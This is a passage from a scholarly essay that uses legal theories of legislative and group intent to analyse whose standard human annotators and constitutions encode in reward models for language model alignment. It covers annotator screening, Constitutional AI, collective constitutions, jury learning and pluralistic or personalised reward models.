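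On his account, a group can intend something directly, or its members can share another intention that commits them to it. Members of Congress seldom read bills closely enough to share direct intentions about particular provisions, but they sometimes commit themselves through formal rules. The Dictionary Act, for example, provides that "person" in a federal statute includes corporations unless the context indicates otherwise, so Congress can intend a statute to cover corporations without any member thinking about it. Such rules settle few of the questions that reach courts, however.

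That leaves informal delegation, such as Solan's suggestion that Congress leaves the details to committees. Doerfler doubts that members have agreed to treat a committee's understanding of a bill as authoritative. Members make speeches rejecting what the committee or the bill's sponsor said it meant, and some congressional staff have admitted that committee reports can include things the drafters couldn't get into the statute. Congress also has no way to reconcile a committee's intentions with those of members who later amend the bill. He compares this to a film studio hiring a second writer to replace a script's ending. The new ending changes how audiences understand the early scenes, even though the second writer didn't touch them.

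One reply is that Congress has become more like a company. In recent decades, the majority party has chosen legislators loyal to its positions to produce committee reports and similar documents, and has decided bill by bill whether to let them do the drafting. Their documents may therefore be better evidence of what the coalition behind a bill wanted. This weakens the worry that committees are unrepresentative, but it does not fully answer Doerfler, because a coalition is not the whole of Congress, and choosing loyal spokespeople does not mean agreeing to be bound by their understanding of a bill.

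An annotation project has much more of the structure that Doerfler finds missing. The employer can say who decides what "harmful" means, and annotators who accept the job on those terms commit themselves to rules they may not yet have read. The guideline's writers then resemble the general counsel, and its definitions work like the Dictionary Act. Quality checks provide some of the coordination that annotators working in separate queues cannot.

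The structure can still fail if nobody has authority over the whole guideline. For example, when a safety team adds a rule requiring warnings, it changes how annotators should apply a style team's older rule about brevity. Answers that supervisors give in a chat room resemble informal norms, and Doerfler objects to courts relying on norms that citizens have no fair chance to learn about. In an annotation project, the practical problem is that annotators who missed an answer will keep judging by a different rule.

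Scholars also disagree about whether people who work only for pay act together at all. The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro imagines a homeowner who pays one contractor $1,000 to scrape off old paint and another $1,000 to put on new paint. The first doesn't care whether the second does the job. Shapiro thinks they have still intentionally painted the house together, while Doerfler thinks the painted house is only the foreseeable result of two separate jobs. If Doerfler is right, annotators who care only about finishing their own queues share no intention either. The developer may not mind, since the homeowner still gets the house they wanted if both contractors follow their instructions.

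But a painter's instructions leave less to judgement than an annotator's. Where the guideline doesn't settle a question, the employer in effect delegates it to whichever annotator receives the pair. The general counsel can give a company one legal strategy because she is one person, or at least directs one department. If forty lawyers each settled their own cases without consulting one another, the company might have forty strategies, even though it had properly authorised every decision.

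### Whose preferences InstructGPT followed

OpenAI's InstructGPT project, published in 2022, openly relied on its designers' standard. In a passage Coyne quotes, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and by proxy to OpenAI's. They wrote the instructions and answered annotators' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room.

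The researchers also selected annotators partly by how closely the candidates' judgments matched their own. According to Coyne, candidates flagged sensitive speech in a small set of prompts, ranked model outputs and wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded. The researchers compared candidates' rankings with their own and used 75% agreement as a soft cutoff. Earlier projects had a similar aim. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) gave annotators about 100 comparisons the researchers had made themselves, and Stiennon and colleagues (2020) defined their goal as producing summaries as good as possible "according to our judgments".

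Annotators can agree with the researchers 75% of the time and still apply very different standards. With two options, an annotator who knows the researchers' answer half the time and guesses the rest will agree with them 75% of the time on average. Two annotators who each reach exactly 75% could agree with each other on 50% to 100% of the pairs. If they depart from the researchers' answers independently, they will agree on about 62.5% (0.75² + 0.25²).

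As with majority voting, scattered departures do less harm than departures with a common cause. Suppose the researchers and annotators agree on all the easy pairs, but most annotators favour the longer reply on the hard ones. Every annotator could pass a 75% test, and the reward model would still learn to favour length. To detect this, the developer would need to check which pairs annotators get "wrong" as well as how many.

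Even perfect screening would not remove differences among the researchers, who may disagree as Smith and Jones do. But the researchers can discuss hard cases and rewrite the guideline, unlike annotators in separate queues.

Coyne contrasts InstructGPT with work at Anthropic by Bai and colleagues (2022), who mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They did not filter annotators by agreement, and hoped that variety and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. At DeepMind, Glaese and colleagues (2022) instead asked annotators about specific rules, such as one about offering financial advice. So a project may have written instructions without meaning its annotators to apply one standard.

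### What a good guideline can leave open

Detailed guidelines can make annotators agree much more. The 2021 paper that distinguished descriptive from prescriptive annotation included a small experiment in which groups of annotators judged the same social media posts for hate speech. Annotators given detailed guidelines agreed with one another far more than those asked for their personal view, and a brief definition alone did not produce high agreement. This is good evidence that instructions can do more than give people a common vocabulary. But judging whether a post meets a definition is a narrower task than judging which of two replies is more helpful, and agreement on the posts tested doesn't show that annotators would apply the rules to new cases in the same way.

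Annotators can also understand and follow every rule but still choose differently when the rules don't decide the case. Suppose a user asks how to pick the lock on their own shed. One reply gives clear steps, while the other refuses and suggests a locksmith. Under a guideline to prefer helpful, truthful and harmless replies, the first may be better on helpfulness and the second on harmlessness. If there is no rule for weighing helpfulness against harmlessness, Ana can choose the first and Bashir the second without either making a mistake.

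Adding principles doesn't necessarily reduce this discretion. Each principle may favour the first reply, the second or neither, so three principles can combine in 27 patterns. In 14 of them, at least one principle favours a reply and none favours the other, so the guideline gives a clear answer. In 12 the principles conflict, and in one no principle favours either reply. With six principles, 602 of the 729 patterns contain a conflict. Real cases are not spread evenly over these patterns, because principles often favour the same reply. Still, a longer list gives annotators more considerations to weigh against one another unless it also explains how to combine them.

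An obvious remedy is to rank the principles by priority, so that annotators follow the most important principle that favours either reply and use their discretion only if none does. But annotators also need to know how large a difference between replies must be to count, and a reasonable threshold can make the guideline incoherent.

Suppose the guideline tells annotators to choose the safer reply if the risks differ by at least 2 points on a ten-point scale, and the more useful one otherwise. The annotators compare three replies about the lock, and everyone agrees on the following scores.

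| Reply | Risk | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A: explains how locks work | 1 | 3 |
| B: also names the tools | 2 | 5 |
| C: gives every step | 3 | 7 |

B beats A, because their risks are close and B is more useful. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because it is safer by 2 points. Every annotator who follows the guideline correctly will give the same three answers, and those answers form a cycle. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three replies the same score.

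These annotators use one standard, agree perfectly, and may well share an intention to apply the guideline, but their target is still incoherent. A different rule would fix this, such as subtracting a multiple of the risk score from the usefulness score and choosing the reply with the higher result. The guideline's writers would then have to decide how much usefulness a point of risk is worth, a decision they may have hoped to avoid by writing separate principles.

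### Annotators who answer different questions

Vague instructions can also leave annotators unsure which role to play. Coyne calls the resulting mixture of labels "fragmentation" and suggests it may partly explain why annotators often agree so little.

Suppose Ana, Bashir and Carol must say whether a reply about a legal way to avoid tax is harmful. Ana asks whether it counts as harmful under company policy, Bashir asks whether it would hurt anyone, and Carol asks whether the public should have access to it. They could agree on all the facts, give different answers, and each be right about their own question. Giving them more examples of harmful replies might not help if each used them to answer a different question.

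The wording of an instruction can make it clearer what annotators are supposed to judge. Coyne suggests that "Which best fits company policy?" calls for the designers' standard. Asking whether most people would find a reply offensive calls for evidence about the community, while asking whether the system should be able to produce the reply invites annotators to exercise authority. "Evaluate whether this output is offensive" can be read in any of these ways.

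A project may also give annotators clear instructions that cannot all serve its purpose. Coyne thinks it is inconsistent to treat annotators as having authority while treating them as an extension of the designers. Their authority depends on representing the public independently. Selecting people who agree with the designers, training them on the designers' examples and overruling them when they differ all reduce that independence. A company that did this could not fairly claim that the public had chosen the resulting standard. Coyne worries that such a claim could make the annotators, rather than the company, appear responsible for the model's behaviour, although the company had kept most of the control.

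Using annotators both to extend the designers' judgement and to provide independent evidence is usually inconsistent, because the two standards may conflict. Coyne finds a minor case in InstructGPT. The project mostly selected annotators for agreement with the researchers, but it also asked candidates how well they could identify speech sensitive to different groups. Their knowledge of such speech is most useful when the researchers are wrong, but a test of agreement may count a correction as an error.

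Evidence and authority are easier to combine. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund's comparison of political representatives with juries. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because of how their members are chosen. A representative panel of annotators could likewise have some authority partly because its judgements are likely to be right.

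He also allows an exception for designers who want to follow someone else's standard, for example by having "offensive" mean whatever the community finds offensive. Annotators who report the community's views would then also be carrying out the designers' wishes, and it would be a mistake to select them for sharing the designers' own opinions. The instruction expresses a single intention, but if the community is divided, annotators who follow it faithfully will record several standards.

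## The view that the standard belongs to the organisation or the reader

A developer who can't find a single standard in annotators' intentions could look for one in the organisation or the reader. Some philosophers hold that an organisation can be an agent with intentions that none of its members has, so the standard for good replies might belong to the company. Other theorists hold that readers construct an intention that makes sense of a published text. On either view, disagreement among annotators doesn't show that there is no single standard.

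### Decisions that every member rejects

In the doctrinal paradox, majorities accept every premise of an argument but reject its conclusion, so a group has to choose what to vote on. List and Pettit recommend procedures that let the group's view on one question follow from its views on related ones. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) describes the simplest, which he calls premise-centred. Members vote on each consideration, and the group accepts the verdict that logically follows, without counting members' votes on the verdict itself.

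A group can reach a verdict that none of its members supports. Pettit imagines employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They will give it up if the danger is serious, the protection is effective and the loss is bearable.

| | Serious danger? | Effective protection? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
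| First employee | yes | no | yes | no |
| Second employee | no | yes | yes | no |
| Third employee | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

All three oppose the sacrifice, but if a chairperson took a show of hands on each consideration, they would announce that the group had approved it. Pettit argues that groups that reason this way have minds of their own, but denies that they have collective consciousness.

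When developers collect a label for each criterion and combine the majorities, a reply can pass even though every annotator would reject it for failing a different criterion. This is a good result if each objection was one annotator's mistake and the others outvoted it, but a bad one if each annotator noticed a real flaw that the others missed.

Voting by criterion doesn't always reduce errors either. Suppose three annotators judge whether a reply is accurate and harmless, and each is right 80% of the time on each question, independently. If the reply meets both criteria, voting by criterion accepts it about 80% of the time, while voting on overall verdicts accepts it about 70% of the time. If the reply is accurate but harmful, voting by criterion rejects it about 91% of the time, while voting on overall verdicts rejects it about 93% of the time. A developer who worries mostly about harmful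 replies might reasonably prefer voting on overall verdicts.

Pettit's own argument concerns consistency, especially over time. Suppose a company's policy team decides in March that its chatbot may repeat anything printed on a medicine packet. In June, a majority votes that the chatbot may not state the maximum dose of a painkiller, which is printed on the packet. The team must now either contradict itself, follow the March decision despite the June vote, or narrow the March decision, even though its members may have had different reasons in March. Pettit concludes that no group can be sure of both following its members' views on every question and staying consistent.

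Critics of group agency reply that members can see where a vote is heading and misreport their views to change the result. The first employee could save the pay rise by claiming that the danger is slight, which would reverse the majority's view on that question. The company would then hold a "belief" about electrocution because one person wanted more money. An annotator who dislikes a reply can likewise mark a fault they don't see.

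### An organisation's own point of view

Collins and Tan developed a more general theory, the "rational unity" account. It draws on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its connections to other states and to behaviour. For example, someone who intends to eat cake believes that they can, prefers eating it to not eating it, and tends to put cake in their mouth. Nothing in this definition requires a brain, so an organisation can have intentions if it has a large enough web of connected states, which Collins and Tan call a rational point of view, and at least some tendency to remove contradictions among those states.

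An organisation's procedures and structures determine what belongs in the web. Everyone at a university might want to bring down the government, but the university doesn't have that aim unless it adopts it through its own procedures, such as a senate vote. For the Australian parliament, Collins and Tan include the text of the bill, its explanatory memorandum, the minister's speech introducing it, committee reports, existing statutes and general knowledge of the subject. The memorandum and the speech count because parliamentary procedure calls for reasons, but a legislator's diary doesn't count, even if it is candid.

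Legislators need not agree about a bill, understand it or vote sincerely. They only have to perform their roles, such as attending committees and voting. This makes the account less demanding than Tan's earlier theory of aggregated intent or Ekins's theory of a shared standing intention.

A developer's point of view might include its published rules, the stated reasons for them and the rulings of staff with authority over hard cases. Ana's taste for comfort would not be part of it. Her labels would count only if the company's procedures made them part of it, for example by adding reviewed labels to an official list of worked examples.

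The account also suggests what to do with labels collected under old guidelines. Collins and Tan think a reader should first try to interpret an old statute and a new one as consistent, and let the new one prevail only if that fails. A developer could treat versions of a guideline the same way, and discard or relabel the old data that the current version contradicts.

Some intentions remain vague even when a reader has considered the whole web. Collins and Tan imagine asking a friend to act on your intention "to be a philosopher", which could mean applying for a PhD or reading in your spare time. If you have said your purpose is to talk with academic philosophers, the friend should submit the application, because purposes support many of a person's other aims. The friend can use their own beliefs about what will work. Collins and Tan call this applying an intention, rather than identifying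 its content, and accept that it won't settle every case.

Pojanowski, in his largely favourable review for Jotwell, was not sure that an intention that can't be attributed to any one person resolves the worry that nobody is responsible for the law. The same worry applies to companies. If a rule turns out badly, people will want to know who wrote it and who could have changed it, even if "the company" did intend it.

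### The hard problem of content

A harder question is what makes an organisation mean one thing and not another. The US Civil Rights Act forbade discrimination against any individual "because of his race". In United Steelworkers v. Weber, the Supreme Court held that this did not rule out companies' voluntary affirmative action programmes, reasoning that Congress had meant to help non-white Americans. But some fact would have to make it true that Congress meant this and not a ban on every racial distinction.

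Poslajko (2025), in *Legislative Intent and the Hard Problem of Content*, argues that legislatures are not complex enough to supply such facts. His reason, given in an earlier talk, *Legislative intentions and the (hard) problem of content* (2024), is that nothing requires a parliament to have even minimal internal complexity, so we cannot treat parliaments as capable of producing intentions with determinate content.

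Functionalism makes this objection pressing. If an intention gets its content from its connections to other states, having few connections leaves that content undetermined. Suppose a company forbids "harmful" replies and every ruling so far has concerned physical injury. The rulings fit a rule against injury and a rule against injury or humiliation equally well. A person who had written the rule could often say which they had meant, but the company would have to hold a meeting, where it might make a new decision instead of reporting an old one. Collins and Tan themselves say that a determinate intention needs a large web of connections, and they call their minimal list for the Australian parliament "rather thin".

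They can reply that people's intentions are indeterminate too. They cite the philosopher David Lewis, who thought that knowing everything a person had ever done would still leave some of their meanings unsettled. So a few gaps don't disprove an intention, but organisations may still have too many. Developers have a better reply, which is that Poslajko's argument rests on how little complexity a parliament must have. A company with thousands of reasoned rulings may have far more than that minimum. Its meaning may be clear enough for the questions those rulings cover, but it will not be for new kinds of request.

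Philosophers also disagree about what it takes for a group to have an intention. Interpretivists think a group has whatever intentions best make sense of its behaviour, whereas functionalists look at its inner workings. Strohmaier (2019), in *Two theories of group agency*, defends functionalism with cases in which two distinct groups always have the same members. For instance, five employees might sit as both a safety panel and a style panel, and know which panel made which decision. Such cases help to show which group made a decision, but do less to show what "harmful" meant in it.

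Poslajko argues against an even stronger view of group minds than Collins and Tan's, but he thinks weaker versions won't give realists what they want either. He prefers to treat legislative intent as something that readers construct, or as a fiction. Pettit rejects the second option. In *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, he argues that talk of group agents is neither a metaphor nor a disguised way of talking about individuals, and that social theory can't do without it. Even if Pettit is right that group agents exist, that doesn't settle Poslajko's question about what they mean.

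### Intentions that readers construct

Readers can often work out what a text means without knowing its author's mind. Boudreau, McCubbins and Rodriguez, in *Statutory Interpretation and the Intentional(ist) Stance*, compare a judge to a driver who sees another car's left indicator flashing. The driver assumes that the other person intends to turn left, although they may have knocked the switch by accident. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance, which means treating something as a rational agent to predict or understand it. People also do this with pets and computers, and Boudreau and colleagues think judges should do it with legislatures. Judges would attribute a metaphorical intention to the legislature to help them work out what the statute means.

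Other theorists give the reader's values a larger role. Collins and Tan quote Trevor Allan, who describes interpretation as an imaginary dialogue with legislators whose commitments to justice "we must broadly take to match our own". Paul Craig complained that supporters of this idea call the intention a metaphor without explaining what it is a metaphor for. In a more legalistic version, legislators who vote for a bill count as intending what it says even if they have not read it, much as people who sign contracts are bound by terms they skipped. By that standard, annotators who accept a job could count as intending everything in the guideline, but this would not make their annotations more consistent.

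The main objection is that different readers may construct different intentions. According to a review in Jotwell, Poggi and Ferraro argue that one can reconstruct a body of law coherently in several ways, each giving a plausible interpretation. Readers also work with only part of the law, and they may not all choose the same part. Requiring coherence may therefore rule out careless readings but still leave several good ones.

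Collins and Tan distinguish their account from this approach by saying that a legislature's intention is complete on the day the bill passes, and that judges' beliefs affect only how they apply it. The distinction matters for assigning credit and blame, but it may make little difference to a developer who needs a label for a reply that the rules don't clearly cover. On both accounts, somebody outside the original procedure has to use their own judgement.

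### When a model reads the rules

AI developers now publish texts that could serve this purpose, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. In Anthropic's original version of Constitutional AI, a language model did most of the reading. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. A model first writes replies to risky requests, criticises each reply using a principle, and revises it. The developer trains a new model on the revisions. That model then writes pairs of replies, a model judges which reply in each pair better fits a principle, and these judgements replace annotators' comparisons in further training.

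The software draws the principle at random each time. Suppose one principle favours the more helpful reply and another the less risky one, and the two replies are lock-picking instructions and a polite refusal. If the software draws each principle half the time, the labels will split evenly, even if the model applies both principles perfectly. The principle behind each label is then hidden context, as an annotator's identity was in pooled human data. The result proved by Siththaranjan and colleagues implies that a Bradley–Terry fit will rank the replies by Borda count across principles instead of people.

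He and colleagues also tested whether different models interpret the same rule in the same way. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and asked five open models whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, the models failed to reach consensus in more than half of the conversations. They failed in more than 85% for two of those rules, one about recognising a right to equality and one about indicating "a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

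Consensus here requires all five models to agree, which is a strict test. If each model independently gave the less common answer 13% of the time, the five would still disagree about half the time. The figures for the two worst rules are more serious, since five coin tosses would disagree about 94% of the time. But some of the disagreement may have come from how the researchers adapted the rules. Anthropic's originals asked which of two replies better supported a value, and the researchers turned them into requirements that every reply must meet. It is hard to judge, for example, whether a reply about spreadsheets indicates a desire solely for humanity's benefit. The models were also modest in size, at 27 to 70 billion parameters, and stronger ones might agree more. The experiment included no human annotators, so it doesn't show whether people would read the rules more consistently.

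Lawyers have long tried to limit this kind of disagreement with rules of interpretation, and He and colleagues borrowed twelve as instructions for the models. One told the models to read a rule narrowly, by its words, another told them to read it broadly, by its purpose, and the other ten came from more specific legal canons. The study focused on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. It measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when all five models agree and about 0.97 bits when they split three to two. For each of these rules, entropy was at or near its highest when the models got no instruction. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement over a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

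He and colleagues claim that, in principle, permitting fewer strategies can never increase disagreement. This is true if readers must all follow one strategy and it always gives the same answer, but it can be false otherwise. If nine strategies lead to approving a reply and a tenth leads to rejecting it, permitting only the tenth and one of the nine changes a nine-to-one split into an even one.

He and colleagues also tried rewriting the rules. A single model judges cases under all twelve strategies, and a second process revises the wording until the strategies agree more often. They report that both methods significantly improved consistency. But a revision can make a rule more consistent by changing its meaning. For example, everyone could apply "never mention medicine" in the same way, but it would be a poor substitute for "avoid harmful medical advice". An optional penalty for undesirable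 changes, such as long edits, limits how much the wording changes. Even a small edit can change the meaning a lot, though, so somebody has to decide whether the new rule is the one the company wanted.

### When the public writes the rules

A coherent point of view may still be only the company's. In the Collective Constitutional AI project, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked the public to write principles instead. He et al. report that around 1,000 American adults took part through the online platform Polis. They submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes, or fewer than 40 each on average, so most people judged only a small part of the list.

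The organisers kept statements that reached a threshold of consensus within the opinion groups they had identified. This differs from simple majority rule. Suppose 900 participants belong to one group and 100 to another, and a statement wins 90% of the first and 20% of the second. It has 83% support overall but would fail if it needed a majority in each group. The organisers then reworded the successful statements as instructions to choose the response that is "more" of some quality, which required them to interpret what participants meant.

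The result was a public constitution, but choosing statements one at a time does not make them consistent. This problem led List and Pettit to recommend other procedures. Participants proposed both that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations and that developers should not train it on "the principles of DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The developers filtered out conflicts like this, though He and colleagues say several remained. They also object that the process left nothing like a legislative history to help later readers, and lacked a good way to tell trolling from sincere but unpopular views. One participant, for example, proposed that the AI "must protect its existence at all costs".

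The same people might have written a different text under another procedure. He and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants chose rules for AI without knowing how the rules would affect them. This made them more concerned with fairness and more willing to protect the worst-off. The text that expresses "what the public wants" therefore depends partly on what the organisers let people know about themselves when they choose.

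Control over the text is also only part of control over the model. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, want the public or its representatives to have a say at every stage, from deciding whether to build the system at all to choosing the data, labelling it and setting what the training rewards. They point out that the people a system affects are usually not its annotators, and may have views about who should do the labelling and whose labels to trust. They would also let the public decide how much weight each affected group gets. They offer a framework for comparing such procedures but have not tried one out. The framework shows how much a company could still decide alone after adopting a constitution that the public wrote.

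### Recovering the annotators' intention or replacing it

One way to tell whose standard a text contains is to imagine the company replacing all its annotators. If the standard belongs to the company, or to a sensible reading of its published rules, it stays the same, so it was not the annotators' intention. Both views therefore replace the annotators' intention with another standard, except where the annotators helped to write the text or the company's procedures made their decisions part of it.

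Replacing annotators' intentions with the organisation's or the reader's standard loses nothing when annotators serve as an extension of the designers, as InstructGPT's mostly did. It loses something serious when the labels are meant to show what a community thinks, because the community's opinion of a reply may differ from anything in the company's rules. It also defeats the purpose of giving annotators authority, unless the public has approved the rules and the readers apply them as the public understood them.

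A company's standard rarely replaces the annotators' intentions completely while people or models still produce the labels. Ana, Bashir and Carol can judge a reply criterion by criterion and still interpret "helpful" in three different ways. Breaking the standard into criteria helps the company see which word they disagree about and rule on what it means. Until it does, the reward model will learn some mixture of the three interpretations, whatever the company's own view is.

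## The view that several intentions should be kept apart

A company that decides what "helpful" means gets a single standard but discards what its annotators Ana, Bashir and Carol each meant by the word. It could instead record the three meanings separately and use all of them. People who favour this approach can agree with the sceptics that a group of annotators often has no single intention. But they hold that the annotators' intentions are still useful, because a model can learn several intentions without merging them.

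### A statute with many intentions behind it

Cross (2022) defends the legal form of this view in *Disaggregating Legislative Intent*. He argues that a statute can convey the intentions of many individual legislators, even if those intentions never combine into one. This is his reply to textualists, who tell judges to stop looking for an intention that Congress cannot form. He calls his alternative disaggregated intent and argues that it fits the Constitution and prevailing ideas of legislative authority. According to Tan, Cross holds that the Constitution requires judges to consider the whole set of intentions.

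A court still has to rule for one side. On Cross's theory, a judge takes the legislators' intentions into account when interpreting a statute, so the judge's method of interpretation can produce a ruling without merging them. Suppose a statute bans vehicles from a park, and some legislators wanted to protect children, some wanted quiet and some wanted clean air. If someone drives a diesel lorry through the park, all these aims count against the driver, and the judge need not ask which one was the legislature's. An electric van is quiet and clean but could still hit a child, so the judge has to decide how much each aim matters. The legislators' intentions do not settle that.

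Some speeches may show more of the range of legislators' intentions than others. Rodriguez and Weingast, whose work Tan summarises, recommend the speeches of "pivotal" legislators, who support a moderate version of a bill. These legislators want neither defeat nor the strongest version, so they have reason to explain the moderate position carefully, and in the process they explain how other factions see the bill. Rodriguez and Weingast sought an aggregated intent, but a judge who wanted to keep the intentions apart could use the same speeches as a guide to the range of views. But treating the moderates' own view as decisive would merge the intentions again.

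### Choosing whose labels decide

*Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) applies a similar idea to annotators, for tasks such as deciding whether an online comment is toxic. The developer trains a model on comments, their labels, and a record of who gave each label, along with facts about the annotators such as gender and race. The model learns to predict how each annotator would label a new comment. The developer then specifies a jury, for example twelve people, half of them women. The software fills the seats with annotators who fit the description and combines their predicted labels into a verdict. It repeats this with many juries so that the result doesn't depend on a single draw.

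A simplified example shows how changing one seat on a jury can change its typical verdict. Suppose a comment insults a group that makes up 10% of annotators. Members of the group would call it toxic 80% of the time, and everyone else 30% of the time. Across the whole pool, 35% of labels would be "toxic", so majority voting would keep the comment. A jury of twelve with four members from the insulted group would produce 5.6 "toxic" votes on average, which is just under half. With five members from the group, the average would be 6.1, just over half.

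Practitioners whom Gordon and colleagues asked to compose juries chose diverse ones, which changed 14% of classification outcomes. The choice of jury therefore matters in practice, but this result doesn't show that the new outcomes were better, because the jury defines what counts as a correct answer.

The jurors' votes are also predictions. If Carol has labelled only a few comments, the model relies heavily on what it learned from people who resemble her. The developer may then believe that the jury includes Carol's view when it really includes an average of the views of people with her age and background.

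### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who showed that standard training ranks replies by Borda count, also proposed an alternative that doesn't require knowing which annotator made each comparison. Their method, distributional preference learning, trains the reward model on ordinary comparisons to predict a distribution of possible scores for each reply instead of a single score. One version outputs a mean and a variance, and another assigns a probability to each of several score levels.

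It may seem odd that anonymous clicks could reveal a spread, but a divisive reply leaves a pattern. Suppose a plain reply has a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while a reply full of jokes has a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 2. If scores are independent and normally distributed, the chance that annotators prefer reply i to reply j is

P(i preferred to j) = Φ((m_i − m_j) / √(s_i² + s_j²))

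where m is a reply's mean, s is its standard deviation and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. The table compares both replies with a poor one (mean −1) and an excellent one (mean 3), each with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Reply | Beats the poor reply | Beats the excellent reply | Score at its 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.36 |
| Full of jokes | 88% | 22% | −1.16 |

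The jokes lose to poor replies and beat excellent ones surprisingly often, so the model can detect that annotators disagree about them. The developer can then rank replies by their mean score, which favours the jokes, or by their 10th percentile, which favours the plain reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried a cautious ranking like the second on the data that mixed helpfulness with harmlessness. It roughly halved how often the reward model preferred a harmful reply, with little loss of agreement on helpfulness.

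The method shows that a reply divides annotators, but not which annotators are on each side. It also treats the scores of two replies as independent, so it can't represent that the annotators who love the jokes are the same ones who find the plain reply dull. A developer needs to learn the annotators' whole standards to capture that connection.

### Several reward models at once

A mixture of reward models keeps intentions apart by giving each component its own ranking. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains that developers typically cluster annotators by demographics or by patterns in their choices, then fit a reward model to each cluster. Without clustering annotators, Halpern and colleagues (2025) fit a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the percentages in the pooled data.

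In the example where 55% of annotators rank three replies A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A, two reward models weighted 55% and 45% reproduce every pairwise percentage exactly, which no single set of Bradley–Terry scores could do. Only this mixture of rankings fits the percentages, so the rankings can be recovered from them.

In other pools, the components of a mixture that matches the percentages may not correspond to anyone's intention. In the evenly split pool, half the annotators rank the replies A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. An equal mixture of B, A, C and C, A, B would match the percentages just as well. It would preserve the amount of disagreement on each pair, and both of its standards would be coherent, but no annotator holds either one.

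### A model for each person

Personalised reward models go further and score each reply separately for each user. Few people provide enough labels to train a separate model, so developers assume that individuals differ in only a few ways. One approach is to learn a few reward components that everyone shares and then estimate how much weight each person gives them. The developer needs a large pool of labels that identify who gave them, plus a handful from each new user.

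Suppose the components are sympathy, practical advice and information. Ana, Bashir and Carol all chose the warm reply to the panicking speaker. If that reply was better on all three components, their choices don't show how each annotator weights them. Ana's choice of a sympathetic page over a checklist for the user who cannot sleep shows much more about her weights, because she had to trade one component against another.

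Well-chosen questions can therefore make up for a shortage of labels. If people differed only in how they weigh sympathy against practical advice, and always answered consistently, each comparison could halve the range of possible weights. Five comparisons would narrow the range to about 3% of its original width. Real people answer less consistently and differ in more ways, so the model would need more comparisons. The components also limit what the model can learn. If Bashir cares about a quality that isn't among them, such as humour, the model cannot learn how much weight he gives it, however many comparisons he makes.

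Personalisation usually also changes whose intentions count. The weights are those of the chatbot's user, who may never have labelled anything for the developer. The annotators supply the general knowledge that some people want sympathy and others want practical steps, and the user determines which standard applies.

### What a second click reveals

These methods require evidence that different people hold different standards. One comparison per person can't provide it, because an even split between a sympathetic and a practical reply may come from indifferent annotators or from two groups with opposite preferences.

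Suppose each annotator makes the same kind of choice about a second prompt. If all of them are indifferent, a person's two clicks will match about half the time. If half always choose sympathy and half always choose practical advice, the clicks will always match. If each half chooses its favourite 80% of the time, the clicks will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A developer who records which clicks came from the same person can therefore tell lasting disagreement from noise.

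*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports more general results of this kind by Chidambaram and colleagues and by Ge and colleagues. In models where scores are a weighted sum of known features, one comparison per annotator is not enough to find the spread of preferences, but two are enough under mild conditions. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues obtained a similar result for annotators who pick the best of three replies. The time an annotator takes to click can also indicate how strong a preference is.

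These results describe the population as a whole. Two clicks from each of a million people may show that 45% of them favour practical advice, but Bashir's two clicks are weak evidence that he is one of them. The theorems also assume that both of an annotator's clicks reflect the same preferences, which may be false if the annotator was guessing what the employer wanted or had no view.

### Three kinds of pluralism

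Keeping standards apart in a reward model doesn't determine what the chatbot should write. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to reflect a range of views. An Overton pluralistic model puts the range of reasonable answers into a single reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the span of opinions that people treat as acceptable in public debate. A steerably pluralistic model answers from whichever perspective it is asked to adopt. A distributionally pluralistic model varies its answers, giving each one as often as people in a given population would.

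Suppose someone asks whether it is wrong to eat meat. An Overton pluralistic model would set out the main positions and the reasons for them. A steerable model could answer as a Buddhist or a cattle farmer might. If 60% of a country's people think eating meat is acceptable, a distributional model of that country would give that answer 60% of the time.

Each kind suits a different purpose. Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating surveys and for creative work, where always writing the most popular story would be dull, but it serves individual users poorly. In the 55–45 example, a model that writes A 55% of the time and B 45% of the time gives a random user their favourite reply only 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²). Always writing A would raise this to 55%, and a steerable model given each user's preference could reach 100%.

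Sorensen and colleagues argued that standard alignment might make models less distributionally pluralistic, and gave early experimental evidence. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a later survey, offers one explanation, "preference collapse", in which further training concentrates a model's replies on a few high-scoring ones even if the reward model scored a wider range well. It also explains how a developer can use a mixture of reward models to serve each kind of pluralism. The system can show several replies side by side, use the component closest to a user's stated preference, or pick a component at random for each reply. It can also distil the components into a consensus statement, though that merges them again.

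### The case for personal models

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for moving from pooled to individual standards. Like *PEBS*, it objects that pooling serves an average person who may not exist, and it stresses the harm to minorities. If 60% of annotators like direct replies and 40% like careful caveats, the model becomes direct and serves the 40% worse every time they use it.

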